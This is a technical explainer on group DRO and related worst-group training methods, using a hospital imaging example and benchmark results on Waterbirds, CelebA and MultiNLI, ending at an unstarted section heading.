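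If the losses stayed the same, hospital C's weight would rise to 0.75 after another update and 0.88 after a third. Normally the gradient steps lower C's loss, and the weights stop changing once all three losses are equal. A hospital whose loss stays lower than the others' gradually loses almost all its weight. The step size controls how fast the weights change. At 0.01, the first update would raise C's weight only from 0.333 to 0.335. Updating the weights adds little to the running time of ordinary training, because computing the losses and gradients takes most of the time. Sagawa and colleagues measured an increase of less than 5%.

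### What the convergence result guarantees

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss if the loss is convex in the parameters. Convexity means that, on the straight line between any two parameter settings, the loss never rises above a straight-line interpolation between its values at the ends. The loss must also be non-negative, at most $B_\ell$, and unable to change faster than a rate $B_\nabla$, and the parameters must stay within a distance $B_\Theta$ of zero. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the parameters over $T$ steps. Its expected shortfall is then bounded by

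$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_g R_g(\bar\theta)\Big] - \min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta) \;\le\; 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\left(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\right)}{T}} .$$

Halving the bound takes four times as many steps, and adding groups also raises the number of steps sharply. If all three constants are 1, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 takes about 76,000 steps with three groups and about 16 million with thirty. These are worst-case figures, and training may well need fewer steps.

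Logistic regression meets the convexity condition, but deep neural networks don't. Qian and colleagues have a weaker result for smooth non-convex losses. For a closely related algorithm, they show that the average squared gradient of the weighted loss shrinks at a rate of $1/T^{1/3}$. A small gradient means the model has nearly stopped improving, but the solution may still be poor.

A large network may also fit every training scan perfectly. Every group's training loss is then zero, so the group weights stop changing, even if the model does badly on new scans from hospital C. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limit how closely the network can fit the training data. They also try adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the group's number of training examples. The added term is larger for small groups because their training loss tends to understate the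 true loss more. With the constant set to 1, it adds 0.01 to hospital A's loss and 0.1 to hospital C's.

### Why fixed upweighting is a different method

The common remedy for imbalance is to upweight small groups, with weights based on how many examples each group has. Group DRO instead bases the weights on how badly the model is doing on each group, and these weights can differ from size-based ones because a small group can be easy and a large one hard.

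A made-up problem with one parameter, $\theta$, shows the difference. The loss is $\theta^2$ on a majority group and $4(\theta-1)^2$ on a minority group that makes up 1% of the data.

| Weight on the minority | Best $\theta$ | Majority loss | Minority loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (ordinary training) | 0.04 | 0.00 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 50% (weights correct for group size) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
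| 33% | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Correcting for group size greatly reduces the worst loss, but it overshoots and makes the majority the worst group. Group DRO would reach $\theta = 0.67$, as would training with a fixed minority weight of one third.

Such a weight always exists in convex problems. Write $h(\theta, q)$ for the loss weighted by $q$. It is convex in $\theta$ and linear in $q$, so if the parameters range over a closed and bounded convex set, a standard theorem allows the minimum and the maximum to trade places:

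$$\min_\theta \max_q h(\theta, q) = \max_q \min_\theta h(\theta, q) = v .$$

Let $\theta^*$ be the group DRO solution, and let $q^*$ be the weights that attain the maximum on the right. No parameters have a weighted loss below $v$ under $q^*$, and $\theta^*$ has a weighted loss of at most $v$ under any weights, including $q^*$. So $\theta^*$ minimizes the loss weighted by $q^*$. In practice, though, finding $q^*$ takes as much work as solving the group DRO problem.

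In non-convex problems there may be no suitable weights at all. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and a single parameter between 0 and 1. Their group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a worst loss of 1.0. A simplified version with only three possible models shows how this can happen:

| Model | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst loss |
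|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in point 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Specialist in point 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The compromise has a weighted loss of 0.6 whatever the weights are. With a weight of $w$ on point 1, the specialists have weighted losses of $1-w$ and $w$, and at least one of these is 0.5 or less, so a weighted average never favors the compromise. Convexity would rule out this example, because a setting halfway between the specialists would then have a loss of at most 0.5 on each point, which is lower than the compromise's loss on both.

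Experiments are needed to tell whether real networks behave like the counterexample. Sagawa and colleagues found that upweighting did only slightly worse than group DRO on two image tasks, but on a language task it did worse on the worst group than ordinary training did.

### When the worst group is merely noisy

Group DRO assumes that a high loss means the model could do better. But hospital C's loss may be high because its radiologists often disagree about the same scan, in which case training cannot remove it.

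Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, construct a small case in which this leads to the wrong choice. The task is to estimate the mean of a number that comes from one of two sources, with squared error as the loss. One source always produces 0.1. The other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. Only two estimates are allowed:

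| Estimate | Loss on the constant source | Loss on the random source | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Minimizing the worst loss gives an estimate of 0.6, which reduces the loss on the random source by 0.03 and raises it on the constant source by 0.21. The random source's loss includes 0.25 of noise that would remain even if the estimate were exactly right.

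Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, show the same failure in training. They gave a linear classifier two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, and flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. The classifier was too simple to memorize the wrong labels, so the noisy group always had the highest loss. Group DRO therefore put all its weight on that group and none on the minority group, which worst-group training is supposed to protect.

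One very bad domain could dominate training, so Qian and colleagues suggest a penalty that keeps the domain weights close to a prior distribution, such as equal weights or each customer's share of the business. The penalty limits the damage from a noisy group, but it also limits the help to a group that the model really is neglecting.

### Subtracting an achievable loss

Another repair is to measure each group's loss against the lowest loss that a model could achieve there. The difference is the regret:

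$$\text{Regret}_g(\theta) = R_g(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} R_g(\theta')$$

Agarwal and Zhang propose minimizing the largest regret instead of the largest loss. In their example, the estimate 0.3 has regrets of 0 and 0.03 on the two sources, while 0.6 has regrets of 0.21 and 0, so minimax regret selects 0.3.

Their training procedure first fits a separate model to each group to estimate its achievable loss. It then updates the group weights exponentially, as in group DRO, but with regret in place of loss. According to *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024), this is a simple change to Sagawa and colleagues' procedure. If the achievable losses in the hospital example were 0.1 at A, 0.1 at B and 1.1 at C, the regrets would be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. One update with step size 1 would then give hospital B the largest weight, 0.38, and hospitals A and C 0.31 each.

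Oren and colleagues had already used an early form of this in their language models. News is harder to predict than restaurant reviews, so training on raw losses concentrated almost entirely on news. To correct for this, they subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of the topic's inherent difficulty. They got the estimate from a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. A bigram model is far from the best achievable, but the correction still works if the model is off by about the same amount on every topic, because adding a constant to every topic's loss doesn't change which topics are worst.

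The estimate of achievable loss is least reliable where it matters most. A flexible model fitted only to hospital C's 100 scans could memorize them, which would make C's achievable loss appear to be zero. C's regret would then equal its raw loss, so the correction would have no effect.

Agarwal and Zhang's guarantee has a similar weakness. It bounds how far the fitted model's worst regret can exceed the lowest worst regret possible, and its main error term is of order $\sqrt{\sigma^2/n}$, ignoring factors for model complexity. The total number of training examples is $n$, and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared weight needed to make the training data resemble a given group. Hospital C's scans are 1% of the data and need a weight of 100, so $\sigma^2$ is 100 and the term is about 0.1 for 10,000 scans. For hospital A it is about 0.01. The basic guarantee applies C's larger error to all three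 hospitals. A scaled version of the method, which divides each group's regret by a measure of its uncertainty, gives each hospital its own error term.

Minimizing regret can also produce a worse compromise than minimizing loss, as another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples shows. Setting a small constant in it to 0.01 gives these numbers:

| Model | Loss on domain 1 | Loss on domain 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
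|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects model 2, whose loss is 0.01 lower than model 3's on domain 1 but 0.5 higher on domain 2. Agarwal and Zhang concede that model 3, the group DRO choice, is arguably better. Minimax regret chooses model 2 because of model 1, which has the lowest loss on domain 1. No model can approach that loss without doing badly on domain 2, but regret on domain 1 still includes the full difference from it.

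The choice between loss and regret also depends on what the developers want to protect. If C's scans are blurry because its scanner is old, its regret may be small even though its patients get the most wrong diagnoses. A regulator might reasonably care about those wrong diagnoses, whatever their cause.

Regret is harder to compute when developers restrict the possible mixtures, for instance because they believe a new hospital resembles A more than B. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) studies a setting with several labeled sources and an unlabeled target. It shows that minimax regret is NP-hard to compute there under general convex restrictions, so no efficient general algorithm is known. The paper's objective uses a reward instead of regret and can handle these restrictions efficiently.

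### Training on the group that helps the others

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi locate the problem elsewhere. Group DRO looks at each group's loss separately and never checks whether training on one group helps or hurts the rest. Their method, Common Gradient Descent (CGD), favors the group whose gradient step would most reduce the total loss over all groups. If $g_i$ is the gradient of group $i$'s loss, a small step on group $j$ reduces the total by an amount proportional to

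$$\sum_i g_i \cdot g_j .$$

The product $g_i \cdot g_j$ is positive when a step on group $j$ also helps group $i$ and negative when it hurts group $i$. CGD raises each group's weight exponentially with its score and then renormalizes the weights, rather than switching entirely to the group with the highest score.

Gradients can differ greatly in size, which makes the raw scores unstable. In practice, Piratla and colleagues keep only the directions of the gradients and take the scale from the losses $\ell_i$. Group $i$'s score is then $\sum_j \sqrt{\ell_i \ell_j}\,\cos(g_i, g_j)$. When all the gradients are at right angles to each other, the score is $\ell_i$ and the weight update is the same as in group DRO.

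With losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, equal starting weights and a step size of 1, the weights after one update depend on how the gradients line up:

| Directions of the gradients | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at right angles (same as group DRO) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| All similar (every cosine 0.8) | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| A and B similar (0.8), C opposed to both (−0.8) | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

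CGD still gives Hospital C the most weight when that hospital's gradient opposes the others, but much less than group DRO does. In the experiment with flipped labels, CGD did not concentrate weight on the noisy group, and its worst-group test loss was 0.25, compared with 0.35 for group DRO.

Another experiment had three groups and no label noise. The correct line between the classes differed by 30 degrees from one group to the next, so the middle group's line was the best compromise. To fit that line, group DRO divided its weight equally between the two outer groups, one of which had only 2 training examples. CGD trained mostly on the middle group, which had 499. The worst-group test loss was 0.77 for group DRO and 0.59 for CGD, so a method can do better on the worst group by training mainly on a different one.

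Piratla and colleagues prove that, for smooth and bounded losses, CGD converges to a stationary point of the equally weighted average of the group losses, where the gradient of that average is zero. They do not prove that it minimizes the worst-group loss. In a convex problem, a stationary point of the average is also its minimum, so CGD would reach the same solution as training with fixed equal weights. In the one-parameter example with the two quadratic losses, that solution is $\theta = 0.8$, where the worst-group loss is 0.64, although 0.44 is achievable. Any advantage over equal weights must come from stopping before convergence or from reaching a different stationary point in a non-convex problem, so the case for CGD rests mainly on experiments.

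### When the groups are unknown

All these methods need a group label for every training example. Without labels, developers can instead minimize the average loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data, a quantity known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The uncertainty set then contains every distribution $Q$ that could make up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the training distribution $P$:

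$$\mathcal{Q}_\alpha = \{\, Q : \alpha\, Q(x,y) \le P(x,y) \text{ for all } (x,y) \,\}$$

A low CVaR protects every group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, even groups nobody has thought of. But protecting a group as small as hospital C requires an $\alpha$ of 1%, and the worst 1% of examples can be a very odd collection.

In the earlier hospital example, the model made 580 errors in 10,000 new scans, only 40 of them at C. The worst tenth contains all 580 errors and 420 correct predictions, so its error rate is 58%. Once $\alpha$ falls below 5.8%, the worst fraction contains only errors and its error rate is 100%. In general, the error rate of the worst fraction is the average error divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 100%. Below that maximum, reducing it is the same as reducing the average error, so the worst-fraction objective is equivalent to ordinary training.

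Losses that vary by degree avoid this, because the worst fraction then depends on how wrong each prediction is. But mislabeled examples often have some of the highest losses. Oren and colleagues found that applying CVaR to individual sentences pushed a language model toward ungrammatical text, and its perplexity on reviews exceeded 80.

They therefore applied it to topics, which they found by automatically sorting the sentences into ten clusters. The definition of $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ limits each topic's weight to its share of the data divided by $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the topics, from highest loss to lowest, make up 10%, 30% and 60% of the data, the hardest topic gets a weight of 0.5, the next gets the remaining 0.5, and the easiest gets none. Group DRO could have given the hardest topic all the weight. Weighting topics found this way protects a minority domain only if the clusters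 at least roughly match it.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) avoids fixed clusters and instead restricts the adversary to simple rules for choosing which examples to upweight. It assumes that the groups that matter differ in a few high-level features, such as the background of an image. In a set of bird photographs, for example, "waterbirds on land" takes few words to describe. Picking out 20 mislabeled photographs scattered at random among 10,000 would take a list of about 200 bits. Formally, the adversary chooses a probability distribution $\delta$ over weighting rules, subject to

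$$\text{KL}(\delta \,\|\, \pi) \le \gamma ,$$

where $\pi$ is a distribution fixed before seeing the data, KL is a measure of how far $\delta$ departs from it, and $\gamma$ is the amount of information that the adversary may use. A smaller $\gamma$ also makes it easier to estimate the worst-case loss from a limited sample.

In practice the adversary is a small network that takes the model's internal features and the correct label for each example, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Its training objective rewards high weights on examples whose loss is above a threshold and penalizes complexity. Training alternates between the adversary and the model, which is trained on the weighted examples. On the bird photographs, accuracy on the worst group was 75.5% with unrestricted CVaR, 86.3% with the restricted adversary, and 91.1% with group DRO, which uses the group labels.

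Restricting the adversary to simple rules helps against random labeling errors because the errors have no simple feature in common. It would not help if the errors all came from hospital C and C's scanner left a recognizable trace on its images. A simple rule could then identify the noisy scans, and the adversary would upweight them just as group DRO does.

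## How well worst-group training protects minority domains

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which a shortcut gives the right answer for most of the training data and the wrong one for a small group. They made the first dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are over water and 95% of the landbirds are over land, so a network can classify most of the images correctly from the background alone. The second dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Few of the men are blond, so predicting dark hair for every man lowers average accuracy only slightly. In the third, MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions often contain negation words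 such as "never", so a network can learn to use these words to predict contradiction.

| Dataset | Training examples | Number of groups | Smallest group | Size of smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 4 | waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 4 | blond men | 1,387 (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 6 | second sentence follows, with a negation word | 1,521 (0.7%) |

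These groups combine an attribute with a label, so they are not quite minority domains. Men make up 42% of the CelebA training photographs, and only blond men are rare. By contrast, Hospital C supplies 1% of the scans, so its sick and healthy patients are both rare. The experiments are good evidence about minorities for whom a shortcut fails, but weaker evidence about a domain that is simply small.

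### Why a perfect fit defeats the method

Sagawa and colleagues started from pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for the images and BERT for the sentences. They trained each network in up to three ways: until it fitted the training data almost perfectly, with a strong penalty on large weights, or for only a short time (early stopping). The test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset and training | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
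|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, near-perfect fit | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, near-perfect fit | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, near-perfect fit | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
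| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

When models fit the training data almost perfectly, group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy as standard training on CelebA and almost the same on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 17 points higher, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly.

The cause is that the generalization gap, the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data, varies by group. Both CelebA models classified at least 99.9% of the training photographs correctly in every group. With every group's training loss close to zero, group DRO had stopped shifting weight toward the worst group. On new photographs, average accuracy fell by about 5 points, but worst-group accuracy fell by 59.

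Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, offer an explanation of why the gap is so uneven. A network can fit every training example by using the shortcut for most of them and memorizing the exceptions. Having memorized one blond man does not help it with the next. They analyze a linear classifier that has more features than examples. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the true label for a fraction $\gamma$ of the $n$ training examples, and a fraction $\eta$ of the labels are wrong. A classifier that uses the genuine feature has to memorize only the wrong labels, $n\eta$ examples. One that uses the shortcut has to memorize

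$$n\left(1 - \gamma + (2\gamma - 1)\eta\right)$$

examples, which is $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ more. With 10,000 examples and $\gamma = 0.95$, that is 500 more when all the labels are right, 400 more when 10% are wrong and 100 more when 40% are wrong.

Gradient descent on such a model favors the solution with the smallest weights. Each memorized example adds to the weights, but a simple shortcut may need smaller weights than the genuine feature. The classifier therefore uses the shortcut whenever this reduction is larger than the weight added by memorizing the extra examples. Wrong labels make that more likely because they reduce the genuine feature's advantage. The analysis covers only linear classifiers, so it does not show that deep networks fail for the same reason.

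### Regularization and the size adjustment

A strong penalty on the squared weights or early stopping prevents the network from memorizing every training example. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient for a ResNet-50 from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. For early stopping, they trained the image networks for one pass through the data and BERT for three. Stronger penalties on BERT did not help.

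A network that can't fit all its training examples must get some wrong, and the training objective determines which ones. Ordinary training (ERM) fit the small groups poorly. With a strong regularization penalty, its training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was only 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Regularization alone therefore lowered ERM's worst-group test accuracy, from 60.0% to 21.3% with the penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping.

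The timing of early stopping also matters. *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (Phan, Wilson and Lei, 2024) tracked a group DRO model's accuracy through training. On Waterbirds, the minority group reached about 91% while the majority was at about 90.5% and still improving. By the time the majority had converged, the minority had fallen to 88%. After ten passes through the data, the gap between the groups grew sharply.

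On Waterbirds, even a strongly penalized group DRO model had a generalization gap of 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. The size adjustment $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ is meant to correct for this difference. The best setting, $C = 2$, adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. If training equalizes the adjusted losses, the smallest group's training loss ends up about 0.23 lower than the largest group's, which leaves room for it to rise on new data.

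The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, where the gaps were more even. With $C = 4$, the adjustment overcompensated on Waterbirds, improving performance on the small groups but worsening it on the large ones.

Developers need a validation set, data kept out of training, to choose the penalty, the stopping time and $C$. Sagawa and colleagues had an unusually good one for Waterbirds because they could paste birds onto any background, and they gave each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) uses a copy of the dataset with 137 waterbirds on land in the validation set and only 55 in the training set. The developers of the hospital model could not create validation examples this way for hospital C. Sagawa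 and colleagues expect tuning to be harder and noisier when the validation data are as unbalanced as the training data.

### Who gains and who loses

Group DRO narrowed the gap between groups on CelebA partly by improving on the worst group, not only by getting worse on the majority. The test set has 19,962 photographs, of which 180 show blond men. Under early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 25.0% to 88.3%, which means it classified 159 of those 180 photographs correctly instead of 45, a gain of 114. Average accuracy fell by 2.8 points, or about 560 photographs. The other three groups together must therefore have lost about 670 correct predictions, roughly six for each one gained among blond men, which lowered their combined accuracy by 3.4 points.

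The accuracy that other groups lose depends on how strongly training favors the worst group. On Waterbirds, moving from fully fitted ERM to strongly penalized group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 84.6% and lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 96.6%. The worst group, waterbirds on land, has a weight of only 1.2% in that average, so the other groups lost about 1 point. Adding the size adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by another 5.9 points but lowered accuracy on the other groups by about 3, a larger loss for a much smaller gain.

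Phan and colleagues report accuracies for every CelebA group after one pass of training. Their method, controllable prompt tuning (CPT), uses the gradients of all the groups to choose each training step. It favors groups with high losses but limits how much a step may hurt the rest.

| Method | Dark-haired women | Dark-haired men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 92.0 | 92.5 | 91.5 | 86.1 |
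| CPT | 92.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 91.7 |

CPT did better on all four groups, so at least some of group DRO's loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Part of the difference could come from the network, because the main version of CPT tunes a small addition to a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. On a ResNet-50, CPT scored 91.4% on the worst group and 92.7% on average, while Sagawa and colleagues' best group DRO model scored 88.9% and 92.9%. The 2.5-point difference in worst-group accuracy corresponds to four or five of the 180 blond men.

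### Simpler methods

Several simpler methods also give small groups more influence. The most obvious is balanced sampling, which draws equally often from each group. Idrissi and colleagues argued in 2022 that simple balancing is competitive with more elaborate methods. Sagawa and colleagues had already compared it with group DRO, tuning every method by its worst-group accuracy on validation data. Test accuracies on the worst group, with standard deviations in parentheses, were:

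| Dataset | ERM | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On CelebA, balanced sampling classified 150 blond men correctly and group DRO classified 160, a difference that could easily be chance. Balanced sampling's 13-point deficit on MultiNLI is unlikely to be chance. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that balancing overemphasized the rare group there at the expense of others. Average accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 82.8% with ordinary training to 81.2% with balancing and 81.4% with group DRO, so balancing lost about as much average accuracy as group DRO without improving worst-group accuracy.

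Kirichenko and colleagues proposed last-layer retraining, which trains a network normally, freezes everything except its final linear layer, and refits that layer on data with equal numbers from each group. Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer on half of the CelebA validation set, a sample with only about 91 blond men. Without balancing, worst-group accuracy was 44.3%. When they discarded photographs until every group was the same size, leaving fewer than 400 in total, it rose to 86.1%. The frozen features were the same in both cases, so the original network had evidently learned to recognize blond hair on men, but its last layer gave that information too little weight.

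Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) does not need group labels for the training data. It briefly trains a first model, treats the examples this model gets wrong as a stand-in for the minority, and trains a second model on data in which those examples appear more often. It still uses group labels in the validation set to choose its settings.

Phan and colleagues collected published results for these methods:

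| Method | Waterbirds, worst | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.0 | 97.1 | 45.0 | 94.8 |
| Training twice | 86.7 | 93.3 | 81.1 | 88.0 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| Balanced by discarding data | 86.9 | 89.2 | 86.1 | 91.3 |
| Balanced sampling | 88.0 | 95.1 | 83.3 | 92.9 |
| Group DRO | 86.7 | 93.2 | 86.3 | 92.9 |

The two rows in which balanced sampling appears to beat group DRO on Waterbirds come from different experiments. The balanced-sampling figures match Sagawa and colleagues' to the decimal, and in their experiment group DRO scored 91.4%, not 86.7%. The two published group DRO results differ by 4.7 points, more than the difference between many of the methods. Last-layer retraining has a further advantage on Waterbirds because the validation data it learns from contain more waterbirds on land than the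 training set does.

### How ERM came to match group DRO

Qiao and Low report that ERM reaches 88.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 40 points above Sagawa and colleagues' figure. They report 87.6% for group DRO in their main table and 88.0% in their appendix. The figures for three of the methods seem to have been swapped between the two tables. Both group DRO figures are within 0.5 points of ERM's, which has a standard error of 1.2.

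The two studies used the same pretrained network and chose models in the same way, by worst-group validation accuracy with early stopping. They differed in how they trained:

| | Sagawa and colleagues | Qiao and Low |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling under "ERM" | groups in their natural proportions | equal numbers from each of the four groups |
| Data augmentation (randomly altered copies of images) | none | standard |
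| Settings tried | three penalty strengths, plus size adjustments for group DRO | 20 sets of hyperparameters in each of three trials |
| ERM, worst group | 47.8% | 88.1% |
| Balanced sampling, worst group | 83.3% | same method as "ERM" |
| Group DRO, worst group | 88.9% | 87.6% or 88.0% |

Qiao and Low used software that draws an equal number of examples from each environment, which in this experiment meant each of the four groups. Their ERM baseline therefore uses balanced sampling, and they point out that it has access to the group labels. In Sagawa and colleagues' results, balancing alone raises worst-group accuracy by 35.5 points, from 47.8% to 83.3%. The remaining 5 points could come from the augmentation, the wider search or chance. Group DRO's score hardly changed between the studies.

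The 2024 result therefore supports balanced sampling as an alternative to group DRO, but it does not show that training without group labels protects blond men. Qiao and Low also concede that their group DRO results were well below those of Sagawa and colleagues and that their search for good settings was far from complete. The shortfall was mainly on Waterbirds, where group DRO scored 84.9% and ERM 86.7%. On CivilComments, where the model classifies online comments as toxic or not, group DRO scored 91.9% and ERM 89.8%.

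Qiao and Low cite several benchmark studies, including one by Yang and colleagues, in which ERM or a simple variant was competitive with specialized methods. On Waterbirds and CelebA, a developer with correct group labels and enough tuning can expect balanced sampling, balanced last-layer retraining and group DRO to protect the worst group about equally well. There is more reason to prefer group DRO on the two text datasets, and strong reason on MultiNLI.

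The choice of training objective still matters with a larger pretrained network. Phan and colleagues adapted a large version of CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and text, to Waterbirds by training only a short prompt of 12,288 parameters. Ordinary training reached 84.3% accuracy on the worst group and 97.4% on average, while group DRO reached 90.5% on the worst group and 95.8% on average.

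### Wrong group labels

If hospital C's scans are sometimes filed under A, every method that relies on the hospital's name will protect C less well. Stromberg and colleagues calculated how quickly balancing loses its effect. They assume four groups, two of them small, each with a share $\pi_0$ of the data. A fraction $p$ of the examples, chosen at random, have the wrong attribute recorded, such as "woman" for a man. Each small group then appears to have the share

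$$\pi_0^{(p)} = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi_0\right),$$

because some members of the large groups have been mistaken for members of it. Balancing on these labels gives each true minority group a share of

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi_0}{4\,\pi_0^{(p)}} + \frac{p\,\pi_0}{4\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi_0^{(p)}\right)} .$$

If each small group is 1% of the data, balancing should raise its share to 25%. With errors in the labels, it does much less:

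| Attributes recorded wrongly | Minority group's true share after balancing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 5% | 7.0% |
| 10% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 1.0% |

Accuracy fell far more slowly than these shares in Stromberg and colleagues' tests on CelebA. With 10% of the attributes wrong, the group labeled as blond men would contain about 82 blond men and about 144 blond women. Last-layer retraining on data balanced by discarding examples still scored 83.0% on the worst group, down from 86.1%, and it scored 78.8% with 20% wrong. On MultiNLI, the same method fell from 73.2% to 65.3% at 20% noise, which is no better than retraining without balancing. On Waterbirds, the errors made no difference because the retraining data already had equal numbers of each background for each kind of bird.

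Stromberg and colleagues' method, RAD-UW, ignores the group labels during retraining. It works like training twice, but only on the last layer. A heavily penalized linear classifier learns the shortcut, and the examples it gets wrong receive extra weight when the last layer is refitted. On CelebA, RAD-UW scored 83.5% at every noise level. At 5% noise it beat upweighting (82.6%) but not discarding data (84.1%), although Stromberg and colleagues say it outperforms methods that rely on group labels at that level. At 10% it beat both. Stromberg and colleagues still used correct group labels in the validation set to tune RAD-UW.

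Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on CelebA with imperfect groups. They replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four attributes that had little to do with the gender shortcut, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Combined with hair color, these five attributes made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO had the right groups and 37.8% for ERM. A related attribute can therefore provide much of the protection if developers know which shortcut to worry about.

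### Groups hidden inside larger domains

Qiao and Low also tested what happens when the recorded domains do not separate the minority from everyone else. They split CelebA into two environments, each with half of every large group, but put a third of the blond men in one and two thirds in the other. The training methods received the environment of each photograph, but not whether it showed a man or a woman. Group DRO scored 71.9% on the worst of the four original groups and ERM scored 71.7%, each about 16 points lower than with group labels.

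Group DRO can gain little from this division because blond men make up only about 0.6% of the first environment and 1.1% of the second. Putting all the weight on the second would raise their share of the training signal only from 0.9% to 1.1%. ERM's 71.7% is still well above the 47.8% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained without balancing, which suggests that augmentation and wider tuning can help a minority even when nobody has labeled it.

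The same problem arises when a minority is spread evenly across hospitals. If patients with a rare form of a disease account for about 1% of the scans at each of hospitals A, B and C, reweighting the hospitals cannot raise that share, so group DRO with hospitals as its groups would hardly help those patients.

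## What an unseen domain must share with the training domains

Suppose that worst-group training has worked well at hospitals A, B and C, and that the model now errs on 9%, 10% and 12% of new scans there. Hospital D wants to install it. The developers could argue that D will be protected too:

1. The model's error is at most 12% at each of the three training hospitals.
2. The error on any mixture of these hospitals is therefore also at most 12%.
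3. Hospital D is a mixture of these hospitals.
4. Therefore the error at D is at most 12%.

New scans from A, B and C can confirm the 12%, and the claim about mixtures is arithmetic. The weak premise is that D is a mixture of the three. That would be true if D were a clinic whose patients all had their scans taken and read at the other three hospitals, but it is false if D's scanner produces images that none of the others could have produced.

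Without that premise, the three error rates put no limit on the error at D. If D's images are unlike any in the training data, the model's labels for them could all be right or all be wrong, and the results at A, B and C would be the same in either case. If only some of D's images are like those from the three hospitals, the error rates give a looser limit. For example, if 70% of D's scans came from a mixture of the three hospitals and 30% were of a new kind, the error could be as high as 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 100%, or 38.4%.

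Mixtures of the training domains also cover very few possibilities. A mixture of three hospitals, A, B and C, can vary only in the shares of A and B, since C makes up the rest, whereas a new scanner can change thousands of pixels. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) note in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that group DRO covers at most one direction of variation per training domain, however many dimensions the data have.

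### When the worst-group objective prefers the wrong feature

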